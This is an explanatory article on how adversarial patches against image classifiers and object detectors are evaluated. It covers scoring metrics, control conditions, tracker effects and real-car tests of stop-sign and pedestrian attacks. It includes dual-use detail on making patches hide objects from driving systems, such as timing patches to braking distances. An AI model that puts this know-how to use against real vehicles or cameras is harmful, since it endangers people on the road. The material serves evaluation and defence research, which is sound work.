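# How adversarial patches are scored: suppression in an unaltered image versus robustness to transformations

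## What an adversarial patch is and the two ways of testing one

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image or object with a pattern chosen to make an image-recognition model fail. It can be a square of coloured noise in a digital photograph or a printed sticker in front of a camera. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known early demonstration. The recognition network VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers laid a printed sticker on the table, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

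Researchers score patches in two ways. In an unaltered-image test, the model receives the patched image exactly as the attacker composed it, and the test scores whether the model fails on that image. "Unaltered" means that nothing changes after the patch is added, although the patch itself changes pixels, often drastically. In a transformation test, a computer first moves, rotates, rescales, recolours or compresses the patch or the whole patched image, and the score is how often the model still fails.

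The choice of test can determine whether a patch counts as successful. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, made patches that succeeded at one exact position in one image and failed when shifted by a single pixel. Such a patch passes a test on the unaltered image but almost always fails when the test shifts it at random.

### What a recognition model outputs

A classifier takes a whole image and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as banana, toaster and notebook. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The network first computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

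If the raw scores are 4 for banana, 1 for toaster and 0 for notebook, banana gets a probability of about 94% and toaster about 5%. If a patch then raises the toaster score to 8 without changing the other two, toaster rises to about 98% and banana drops to about 2%. So a patch can suppress the true class without covering the object.

An object detector locates and labels many objects in one scene. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps for YOLO v2, a fast detector of that time. The network divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five rectangular boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has a position and size, a confidence that it contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. In the original YOLO design, described in *You Only Look Once* (2015), the confidence also reflects how well the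 box fits the object. Multiplying the confidence by a class probability gives the box's score for that class, so a box with confidence 0.8 and a stop-sign probability of 0.9 scores 0.72 as a stop sign.

The detector then filters the boxes in two steps. It first discards every box whose best score is below a cut-off. Eykholt and colleagues give 25% as the default for YOLO v2 but report using 10% in their own experiments, so a stop sign that scores 20% would be a miss at the default setting and a detection at theirs. The detector then removes duplicates, since several boxes usually land on the same object. Where boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score. This step is called non-maximum suppression, but it is a routine part of detection and is unrelated to an attack that suppresses recognition. Most detectors built on convolutional networks, long the standard type of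 network for images, still work this way, according to Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Ultralytics YOLO26*. Some newer designs, including theirs, can produce a single box per object directly.

An attacker who wants to remove a stop sign from this output has to push every stop-sign box below the cut-off, because a single box above it counts as a detection. Eykholt and colleagues therefore made their patterns by lowering the highest stop-sign probability found in any box of any cell. They also point out that robustness is harder to achieve when the sign moves within the frame, because it falls into different cells, which use different network weights, and the same pattern has to work on many of them.

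### The patched image as a formula

One line describes how a patch enters an image:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The original image x is a grid of pixel values. The pattern p is a grid of the same size. The mask m holds a 1 wherever the patch sits and a 0 everywhere else, and x' is the patched image. The dot means multiplication pixel by pixel. A strip of four grey pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, is enough to see it work:

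| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image x | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Mask m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pattern p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Patched image x' | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The pattern replaces the original pixel where the mask is 1, and the original pixel stays where the mask is 0. A colour image works the same way, with three values per pixel.

Earlier attacks on image models mostly used a faint perturbation that covers the whole image. The attacker changes each pixel value by a small amount, up to a fixed limit usually written ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses pixel values from 0 to 255 and keeps ε at 16 or below in most experiments, because people see a change of that size as slight noise, if they notice it at all. On the scale of the strip above, a limit of 16 lets the third pixel move from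 0.7 to between about 0.64 and 0.76, whereas the patch changed it to 0.0.

A patch does the opposite, changing few pixels by any amount. Karmon and colleagues used patches of 42 by 42 pixels in images of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), which presents a defence, states the usual assumption that the attacker changes a small region, with no bound on how much each pixel changes. *CertMask* (2025), which presents another defence, makes the same assumption and allows arbitrary content anywhere in the image, provided it fits a rectangle of known size. A patch is limited chiefly by its area, and sometimes also by rules on the number of patches or where they may go. Some attackers also limit how much each pixel can change. Brown and colleagues, for instance, tried patches that had to stay close to a chosen starting picture, so that they would look less odd to a person.

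### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model reports one wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, like the toaster. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, which is easier and sometimes trivial. Kurakin and colleagues remark that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with many similar classes, an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Against detectors, an attacker can also use a disappearance attack, which stops the detector from reporting the object. Eykholt and colleagues also tried the opposite, which they call a creation attack, with stickers that made a detector report stop signs where there were none. This makes the model fail without suppressing any detection.

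The attacker's knowledge varies separately. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. This attacker can compute how a small change to each pixel would shift the output and adjust the pattern step by step. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally and can at most submit images and see the outputs. This attacker may also build a patch on a substitute model and hope that it works on the real one. Cases in between are called gray-box. White-box tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker, and NIST defends them as a way to show how a system holds up in the worst case.

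An attacker can know everything about a model and still be unable to feed it image files directly. Kurakin and colleagues had full knowledge of their classifier, but they showed it printed images through a phone camera because earlier work had assumed that the attacker could feed data straight into the model. An unaltered-image test makes the same assumption, however much the attacker knows. This suits an attack that takes place entirely inside a computer, but it is unrealistic for a street camera, because placing a sticker in view does not let the attacker feed data directly into the model.

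### The two standards in symbols

Let s stand for success: s equals 1 if the model's output on an image meets the attacker's stated goal, and 0 if it does not. The unaltered-image standard is then simply

s(x')

for one patched image, or the average of this number over a set of patched images. For the transformation standard, let t be one transformation, such as a rotation by 12 degrees, and let T be the distribution from which the tester draws it, such as all rotations up to 20 degrees either way with equal chance. The score is

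E over t drawn from T of s(t(x'))

where E means the expected value, that is, the average. Nobody can try every angle, so testers sample. If they draw 1,000 rotations and the attack succeeds in 640, the estimate is 0.64. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, used this measure for targeted attacks, under the name "adversariality", with 1,000 random transformations for each of their two-dimensional examples. They also introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), a way of choosing the pattern so that this average comes out high. The score itself applies to any patch, however its maker arrived at it.

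The unaltered-image test is the special case in which T contains a single transformation, "do nothing". A robustness score means little without its T, since two patches that both score 0.64 are very different if one was tested over rotations up to 20 degrees and the other over rotations up to 90 degrees.

The transformation t can act on the whole patched image or on the patch alone. Compression usually changes the whole image. A shift or rotation often applies only to the patch before it is placed in the image, so the mask has to move with the pattern. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) write out this second version for attacks on robots in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, with a new random placement for each camera frame. In the four-pixel strip, sliding the patch one place to the left gives 0.9, 0.0, 1.0, 0.6 instead of 0.9, 0.8, 0.0, 1.0. Three of the four values change, although a person would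 call it the same patch. If the attacker instead computes a new pattern for the new position, the result is a second patch with its own unaltered-image test, which does not measure the first patch's robustness.

In a physical test, someone prints or displays the patch and a camera records it. The printer, light, angle and lens together transform the patch, and nobody can write down the exact distribution of these transformations. Computer transformations imitate them only in part. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) object that computer transformations treat the patch as a flat overlay, which can keep facing the viewer when a real sticker would be slanted, partly hidden or too small to matter. They prefer to report the operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions under which one fixed patch succeeds, rather than an average alone. An average success rate of 0.5 could come from a patch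 that always works up close and never at a distance, or from one that works half the time everywhere.

### Robustness, universality and transfer

A patch is robust in this sense if it still works when the way it is viewed or processed changes. Two other properties are easy to confuse with robustness. A patch is universal if it works on many images, and it transfers if it works on many models. Three hypothetical patches, all made with model A, show that a patch can have any one of these properties without the other two.

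- **Robust only:** a patch made for one photograph of a stop sign. Model A misses the sign wherever the patch lies in that photograph, at any angle, even after heavy compression. In a photograph of another stop sign the patch does nothing, and model B detects the sign in both.
- **Universal only:** a patch for the bottom right corner. Pasted at exactly those pixels, it makes model A mislabel almost any photograph. A shift of a few pixels ends the effect, and model B is immune.
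- **Transferable only:** a patch made for one photograph and one position. Models A, B and C all mislabel that exact file. After a small rotation, or in another photograph, all three are right again.

Real attacks tend to mix these properties. The published case closest to the stop-sign example is the work of Athalye and colleagues, who made each of their two-dimensional examples for a single image and a single classifier, then tested it over random transformations. However, they spread a faint change over the whole image instead of using a patch. Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that was both universal and robust, so they averaged over images, positions and transformations when making it. They checked transfer separately, by making a patch with four models and testing it on a fifth. Karmon and colleagues also made a second set of patches that were universal and somewhat robust, since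 they worked across many images and positions, but these did not transfer beyond the model used to make them.

Karmon and colleagues nevertheless call those patches "transferable", and such overlaps in terminology are common in the literature. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, call an attack universal when its performance does not depend on the image "or the model", which makes transfer part of universality. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses "transferability" to cover success on unseen detectors, success on unseen datasets, and success after printing and photographing. Only the last of these concerns robustness, and a patch could score highly on the first two but still fail when tilted slightly.

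## What counts as suppressing recognition

Both standards count successes, so they depend on how the tester defines a success, and researchers have used very different definitions. Some accept a lower score from the detector, others require the object to disappear from its output, and a few test whether a car drives past a stop sign without stopping. A patch that halves a detector's scores may not change how the car drives.

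### Four measures on five objects

Suppose we run a detector on five stop signs, first bare and then with a patch. Each sign's score is the score of the best correct box on it.

| Sign | Score without the patch | Score with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Mean confidence falls from 0.76 to 0.35, or by 54%. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) uses the confidence of the targeted object to score one type of patch. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) defines a similar measure, the average reduction in objectness, which is the detector's score for whether a box contains an object. These measures capture partial effects, which helps when comparing two weak patches. But sign A loses more than a third of its confidence and still appears in the output at a cut-off of 0.5.

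The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attack meets its stated criterion. Here the criterion is that the detector finds the bare sign and misses the patched one. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector finds four bare signs and the patch suppresses three of them, so the ASR is 75%. At 0.25, it finds all five and the patch suppresses only D and E, so the ASR is 40%. If the tester divides by all five signs at the 0.5 cut-off, the ASR rises to 80%, because sign E counts as a success even though the detector missed it without the patch.

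Published tests use different confidence cut-offs. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) used 0.4 for a person detector. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) used 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for detectors that search for whatever the user names, because those are the usual settings for each type.

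Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single confidence cut-off. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A box is correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. As the cut-off drops, the detector finds more objects but also reports more false boxes, so recall rises and precision tends to fall. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. When there are several classes, researchers average AP across them to get mean average precision (mAP).

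*Patch of Invisibility* (2023) gives a simple version of the average precision calculation. The boxes are ranked from highest score to lowest, and the precision is recorded each time a box matches a real object. Average precision is the mean of these values over all real objects, counting zero for any object that no box matches.

Suppose the detector also mistakes a red advertisement for a stop sign, with a score of 0.50 in both conditions. Without the patch, signs A to D rank above the advertisement, each at a precision of 1, and sign E ranks below it at 5/6, for an AP of 97%. With the patch, the advertisement moves up to second place, the precisions become 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, and AP is 81%. AP falls by only 16 points although mean confidence has more than halved, because AP depends on the order of the boxes, not the size of their scores. Without the advertisement, AP would be 100%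 in both conditions. If the detector discards every box below 0.25 before the calculation, signs D and E add nothing and AP with the patch drops to 48%.

AP also depends on what the tester treats as the truth. *Eigenpatches* (2023) uses a dataset's own annotations of people and reports that mAP fell from about 73% to 46% under attack. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the detector's output on clean images, so the score without a patch is 100% by definition. A final mAP of 46% would be a loss of 54 points on that scale, against 27 in *Eigenpatches*. This second method leaves out people the detector would have missed anyway.

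The score also depends on how much a predicted box must overlap the true box to count as correct. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) averages AP over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, so a patch can lower the score by making the boxes fit badly, even if the detector still finds every person.

AP under attack depends on the detector as well as the patch. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked 11 detectors with patches made for them. With no defence, the average AP for detecting people ranged from 4.56% on one detector to 65.14% on another.

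Attack gain corrects for failures that would have happened without the attack. Yuan and Zhang define it as the success rate with the patch minus the failure rate of the same model in the same conditions without it. At the 0.25 cut-off, the detector finds all five signs without the patch, so the gain is the full 40 points. A stricter baseline is a plain grey square of the same size. If the grey square makes the detector miss one of the five signs, the gain over it is 20 points, and half of the patch's apparent success came from covering part of the sign.

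### What each control rules out

A test without a patch shows how often the model fails by itself. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. Averaged over nine distance ranges, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues had an attack success rate of 71.2% against the detector YOLO v2. But YOLO v2 also missed every bare sign beyond 20 metres and more than two thirds of those between 15 and 20 metres. Its failure rate on bare signs, averaged the same way, was about 66%, so the attack added roughly five percentage points. At 4 to 5 metres, the detector never missed the bare sign, but the patch hid the sign in 41.8% of frames. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the bare one.

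Testing with a grey patch rules out occlusion, where the model fails only because something covers the object. Brightness may also matter, so *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) covers the same area with several levels of grey, and *Eigenpatches* uses eleven plain grey patches.

Liang and colleagues point out that subtracting the grey result can also understate a patch's effect. If a grey square hides 60% of people, a patch that hides all of them gains only 40 points, although no patch could do better. They therefore use a conditional ASR, which excludes every image on which the grey square alone causes a failure and measures the share of the remaining images on which the patch causes one. In the five-sign example, if the grey square hides sign E, four signs remain and the patch hides one of them at the 0.25 cut-off, so the conditional ASR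 is 25%. However, each model is then scored on a different set of images. Of 999 street scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, only 305 remained for one model, presumably the easier ones.

Testing random noise rules out the possibility that any busy, colourful texture would suppress detection as well as an attack patch. Thys and colleagues placed noise patches on photographs of people the same way as their attack patches. They used the detector's own boxes as ground truth, so recall without a patch was 100%. Noise lowered it to 87.14% and their best patch lowered it to 26.46%, so about 61 points of the fall came from that patch's particular pattern. Another of their patches lowered recall to 77.58%, but noise alone accounts for more than half of its apparent 22% success rate.

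When an attack makes the model report a different object, the right control is an ordinary picture of that object. If a photograph of a toaster, the same size as the toaster sticker and in the same place, also produces the label "toaster", the model has merely labeled the more prominent of two objects. This control would have helped Thys and colleagues when one of their patches came to look like a teddy bear and the detector reported a teddy bear instead of a person. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019), which places its patches away from the object, addresses a related scoring problem by deleting false boxes that overlap the patch before computing AP. This keeps AP from falling merely because the detector reports the patch itself.

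### From a lower score to a missed stop sign

Several more steps must follow a lower score before it changes what a car does. First, the detector must drop the box, usually because the score falls below the cut-off. Yan and colleagues also try to push boxes off the person and to have them discarded when the detector removes duplicates. They argue that if an attack only lowers the score, the other parts of the detector can compensate.

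All of this concerns a single frame, but a car's camera commonly delivers about 20 frames a second. A driving system passes the detections to a tracker, a program that links boxes from successive frames into one object. According to Wang and colleagues, a tracker usually starts following an object after H detections in a row and drops it only after R misses in a row. The driving software Autoware uses H = 3 and R = 5, and one research tracker uses H = 4 and R = 40. At 20 frames a second, the part of the system that plans braking loses a tracked sign only after a patch has hidden it without a break for a quarter of a second in Autoware, or for two seconds with the research tracker.

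Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks achieve this. They tried five pairings of three attacks and four detectors, and used their film to measure how often each detector found the patched sign at each distance. They then put these rates into a driving simulator. If a patch hid the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator removed a random 60% of the car's detections at that distance. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and speed control from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program. It made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

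The attacks' per-frame success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2% and averaged about 45%, but the car stopped at the line in every run. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to brake, and under one of the attacks YOLO v3 still had a detection rate of 90.4% between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker was therefore already tracking the sign before the car had to brake, and the patch's successes at other distances did not prevent the car from stopping.

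The team then designed new patches around the distances at which a missed sign still affects braking. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLO v5 at 35 mph, it rose from 0% to 100%, while the per-frame ASR rose from 41.0% to 62.3%. So a per-frame average, high or low, is a poor predictor of what the car will do.

The zero violation rate for the older patches also depends on the car's tracker settings and braking. With Autoware's tracker settings and gentle braking, the original patch against YOLO v5 caused violations in 50% of runs at 35 mph, and with harder braking it caused none. The results were worse for pedestrians than for stop signs. An older adversarial T-shirt design, used without changes, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs. The simulation may also understate the danger, because it drew missed detections at random. Successive frames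 look alike, so real misses probably occur in consecutive frames, and consecutive misses make a tracker drop an object. The authors say that the effect on real vehicles remains unclear.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an attack that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how far such results generalise. They drove four recent car models from major brands towards stop signs and 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park. They had no access to the cars' software, so they made the patches on two public detectors, using three published methods. One car read both kinds of sign and the other three read one kind each, which gave five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations with the methods and detectors. They counted an attack as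 successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Every car displayed the unpatched signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any of three tries. The other two worked every time, both against the same car's stop-sign display. The overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for patches transferred from one academic model to another.

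One possible reason is a design that the paper calls spatial memorization. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. Against such a car, a hiding patch has to work throughout the approach, because one second of detection is enough to store the sign. A patch that creates a false sign needs to work only once. In the paper's example, a hiding patch never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half. Its per-frame average is 50%, but the car displays the real sign every time. A false-sign patch with the same pattern would fool the car every time.

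They turn this into a formula for hiding attacks. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let f₁ to fₘ be the per-frame success rates in them. The estimated chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is

f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

Multiplying the success rates for five stretches gives 59% if each rate is 90%, and 3% if each is 50%. The team applied this formula to printed stop signs, using the detector that each attack was designed against. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues dropped from a per-frame average of 56.8% to 6.6%, and two later attacks dropped from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. These results are estimates that treat the stretches as independent. If a patch that works in one stretch is more likely to work in the next, the true figures are higher.

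Memory cannot explain all of the results on the real cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The patches may have failed to transfer to unfamiliar software. The low test speed also favoured the cars with memory. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph for safety, so a 50-metre approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph it would take less than four seconds, and a patch would have to work for far less time.

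### Mislabelled, displaced and flickering objects

A patch suppresses recognition if the model no longer reports the true class or object, even if it reports something else. For example, a patch that makes a detector label a person as a teddy bear counts as suppression. A system that counts people will miss that person, but a car may still brake for a teddy bear in its path, so changed labels are worth reporting separately from missing boxes. To make a car store the wrong speed limit, a patch has to work from far away if the car keeps its earliest reading, or up close if later readings replace earlier ones.

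*APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographs of printed patches, counts a "fooling event" when the detector reports an object that overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10. This can happen while the detector still finds everything else in the picture, so the rate of fooling events does not measure suppression, although the two are easy to confuse.

Displaced boxes are harder to judge. Liang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. The model may return no usable box (omission), draw its box around the patch instead of the person (substitution), or draw it somewhere else (displacement). Against YOLO11s, a small conventional detector, their patch had a conditional ASR of 78.3%, and omissions accounted for 72.8 points of that. They also attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model that takes an image and a written request and returns the box as text. The rate there was 20.1%,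 with 18.7 points from displacement and none from omission, so a tester who counted only missing boxes would have scored that patch at zero.

Liang and colleagues count all three as failures and consider a misplaced box potentially more dangerous than a missing one, because the rest of the system receives what looks like a valid detection. This is convincing when the box is far from the person. But their threshold is an IoU of 0.5, and a correctly sized box falls to that value when it shifts sideways by a third of its width. A slightly larger shift counts as a complete failure even though the box still covers almost two thirds of the person. A displaced box can therefore count as suppression only if the overlap threshold is stated, and it needs its own column in the results.

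If a patch hides an object in one frame out of ten, the per-frame ASR is 10%. If those misses are evenly spaced, Autoware's tracker never drops the object, because it does so only after five misses in a row, and the success rate at the level of the tracked object is zero. If the patch hides the object in nine frames out of ten, the per-frame ASR is 90%, but a tracker that needs three detections in a row never starts tracking the object, so suppression is complete. If the research tracker with R = 40 was already tracking the object before the patch took effect, it keeps doing so, because one detection in every ten frames is enough to maintain the track.

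## Suppressing recognition in one unaltered image

Karmon and colleagues chose to test on unaltered images, which is easier, because they were more interested in finding a classifier's blind spots. Unlike Brown and colleagues, they did not attempt a physical attack.

### One pattern for one image and one position

The classifier was Inception v3, a leading model of the time, trained on ImageNet. For each trial the researchers picked a photograph, a wrong target class and a position at random. They kept the positions near the corners, where the patch of 42 by 42 pixels was least likely to cover the main object. They then adjusted the pattern step by step to increase this difference:

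M(target class | x') − M(source class | x')

Here x' is the patched image, the source class is the classifier's original prediction, and M is the raw score of a class before softmax. If the source class, banana, has a raw score of 4 and the target class, toaster, has a raw score of 1, the difference is −3. A patch can raise it to 4 by raising toaster to 8, or by raising toaster to 6 and lowering banana to 2. Raw scores suit this search because each can move independently, whereas softmax probabilities always add up to 1. In practice, the researchers pushed down the score of whichever class ranked highest at each step, starting with the source class. The search ended when the target class reached a probability of 90%, or after 10,000 steps.

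The classifier gave the target class a probability of at least 90% in 79% of trials and ranked it first in 91%. In 98% of trials it reported a class other than the original, which is the measure of suppression. The success rate therefore varies by 19 percentage points depending only on the criterion.

The counts behind these percentages are slightly inconsistent. Karmon and colleagues describe 100 combinations of image, target and position, but give the 79% as a share of 110 and later mention 75 confident successes out of 100. The 79% could be 79 out of 100 or 87 out of 110, but not 75 out of 100. The discrepancy is too small to affect the overall finding.

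These patterns failed when shifted by a single pixel, and the classifier went back to the original class with high confidence. They also failed when moved to another photograph, unless the researchers moved a border of the surrounding image with them. The researchers report both as general findings, without a success rate. The fragility is unsurprising, since the search scored patterns at only one position in one photograph and did not favour those that would also work elsewhere.

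### Values that no image file can store

Inception v3 takes each colour value as a number from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full brightness). A researcher with direct access to the network can also enter values outside this range, such as 3 or −2, which no ordinary image file can hold. Karmon and colleagues call patterns with such values "network domain" and compare them to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. Their "image domain" patterns stay between 0 and 1.

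All the results above come from network-domain patterns. The paper shows these patterns rescaled, so a patch copied from the page would not be the one the researchers tested.

In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) ran the LaVAN attack on the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, again with Inception v3 and a patch of 42 by 42 pixels. They describe the noise as free to take any value within the image range. They placed the patches along the borders and allowed up to 1,000 steps per image. The classifier's accuracy fell from 75.61% to 11.00%, so the patches suppressed the true class in at least 85% of the photographs that it had classified correctly. Valid pixel values are therefore enough for a strong attack on a single image. However, the 98% and the 85% come from different set-ups, so the difference between them does not cleanly measure the effect of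 the range limit.

The second LaVAN experiment gives a direct comparison. Karmon and colleagues made one pattern for each of 14 target classes, in network-domain and image-domain versions. At each step of the search, they placed the pattern at a random position in a photograph drawn at random from a set of 100. They then pasted each finished pattern into the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. The first column of results below repeats the single-image experiment.

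| Criterion | One image, network domain | Many images, network domain | Many images, image domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class at 90% probability or more | 79% | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target class ranks first | 91% | 89% | 74.1% |
| Original class no longer ranks first | 98% | 100% | 78.9% |

Without a limit to valid pixel values, the patterns made for many images suppressed the original class every time, even in photographs that weren't used to make them. Adding the limit reduced suppression by 21 points.

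These patterns also worked in other positions. The researchers slid the network-domain versions across whole photographs in steps of two pixels. On average, the original class was no longer the top prediction at 97% of positions, and the target class reached 90% probability at 83% of them. The 83% is almost twice the 43% from the bottom right corner, possibly because a patch near the middle often covers part of the object, which a corner patch rarely does.

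Results also varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. With image-domain patterns, photographs of bananas received an average probability of 98% for "baseball" but only 6% for "volcano". The patterns had little effect on photographs of academic gowns, which averaged 18% for "baseball" and 2% or less for every other target. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can more easily imitate a class with a distinctive local texture than a class that depends on overall shape.

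### DPatch and the object detectors

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPatch*, applied the same kind of test to object detectors. They placed a patch in the top left corner, usually away from the objects, and trained it to make the detector treat it as the only object in the scene. Their untargeted patch measured 40 by 40 pixels. Without the patch, Faster R-CNN had a mean average precision (mAP) of 75.10% and YOLO had 65.70% on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with 20 classes of object.

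According to the paper's text, both detectors score zero under the untargeted attack, but its table gives 2.90% for Faster R-CNN and 0.00% for YOLO. The 20 class results listed beside YOLO's score average 3.4%, the figure later researchers quote. By any of these figures, the patch reduced both scores to zero or close to it.

Two later studies cast doubt on what that score means. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) points out that Liu and colleagues never clipped their patches to the valid pixel range, so the patched images did not correspond to real images. Lee and Kolter trained patches against YOLOv3, which had an mAP of 55.4% without a patch. An unclipped DPatch lowered this to 9.21%, and a clipped one only to 39.6%. But they trained the clipped patch with random rotations, sizes and brightness and tested it at random positions, while the unclipped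 patch stayed in one corner. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of clipping from that of the transformations.

Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, removed that ambiguity by clipping the patches and leaving them at the position used in training. They measured YOLOv2's AP for detecting people in photographs where nobody overlapped the patch, both with and without the false boxes that the detector drew on the patch itself.

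| Patch | AP with false boxes on the patch | AP without them |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 76.13% | 76.13% |
| DPatch | 71.42% | 75.01% |
| Lee and Kolter | 10.56% | 74.36% |
| *Role of Spatial Context* | 59.36% | 59.47% |

The clipped DPatch had little effect even in its own corner, so much of its original strength probably came from pixel values outside the valid range. Nearly all of the large effect of Lee and Kolter's patch in the first column comes from confident false boxes on the patch itself. The patch from *Role of Spatial Context* has a much smaller effect in that column, but it is the only one of the three that clearly reduces the detection of people elsewhere in the image.

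The second column may understate suppression, however, because Labarbarie and colleagues kept every box with a score above 0.0005. A person whose score fell from 0.9 to 0.01 would still count as found, although a detector with a normal cut-off would miss that person. Their result shows that AP can collapse without objects disappearing, but not how many people a working system would have missed.

They also moved the patches to the opposite corner. With false boxes left out, the patch from *Role of Spatial Context* had lowered the detector's score by about 17 points at its training position, but it lowered the score by about 4 in the new corner, measured against a matching set of clean photographs. This loss of effect was milder than that of the LaVAN patterns after a shift of one pixel.

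### A contest with exact files

In 2020 Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran a contest on hiding objects from detectors, as part of the CIKM AnalytiCup, a set of competitions attached to a computer science conference. The contest drew 1,701 teams. Each team submitted altered versions of about 1,000 photographs of 500 by 500 pixels, and the organisers ran four detectors on them. The teams knew only two of the detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN.

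The winners, Liu, Zhu and Huang (2020), in *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection*, give the score for one image and one detector as

(1 − min(B, B*) / B) × (2 − R / 5000)

B is the number of boxes the detector outputs on the original image, B* is the number on the patched image, and R is the total area of the patches in pixels. The same formula appears in two other entrants' papers, and *Object Hider* (Zhao, Yan and Wei, 2020), one of the two, attributes it to Alibaba. The final score is the sum over all images and all four detectors.

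The 5,000 in the formula is also the limit on the area, 2% of the 250,000 pixels in each image. A second rule allowed at most ten patches. *Fooling Object Detectors* (Zhang, Wang and Ruan, 2021) defines a patch for this purpose as a connected region, where pixels are connected if they touch at a side or a corner. Each pixel could change by any amount.

Suppose a detector reports ten boxes on the original image. A 1,000-pixel patch that removes seven of them scores 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26. A patch that uses the full 5,000 pixels and removes all ten scores 1 × 1 = 1. The smaller patch scores higher despite leaving three boxes. Because the contest score combines attack strength with patch size, a reader needs the patch's area to work out the success rate.

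Some details of the formula matter for anyone comparing results:

- The first factor only counts boxes. A patch that only changes an object's label therefore scores nothing.
- The original boxes serve as the truth, so removing a false box earns as much as removing a correct one.
- Extra boxes cannot push the score below zero, because min(B, B*) never exceeds B.
- According to FenHua (2020), in *DetDak*, a description of the contest posted with one team's code, using fewer patches also raises the score. In the formula only their total area counts, and their number matters only for the limit of ten.

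An image can earn at most 2 points per detector, so the maximum was about 2,000 per detector and 8,000 overall. The winning score was 3,761. Much of the gap probably came from the unknown detectors. Bao's fourth-place entry, described in *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection*, scored 1,610 on YOLOv4 and 1,174 on Faster R-CNN, but only 356 on the two unknown detectors together, or 9% of the points available there. All four detectors received the same files, so the low score reflects poor transfer between models, not the effects of moving or rotating the patch.

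The rules also influenced the patches' shapes. Liu, Zhu and Huang joined important pixels with lines, Bao drew thin crosses over the objects, and Zhao and colleagues used grids. Bao concedes that square or round patches are easier to make physically, but considers them wasteful when the pixel limit is small. Fine lines spread the effect over a wide area while changing few pixels, which helps when each changed pixel lowers the score and the image file arrives intact.

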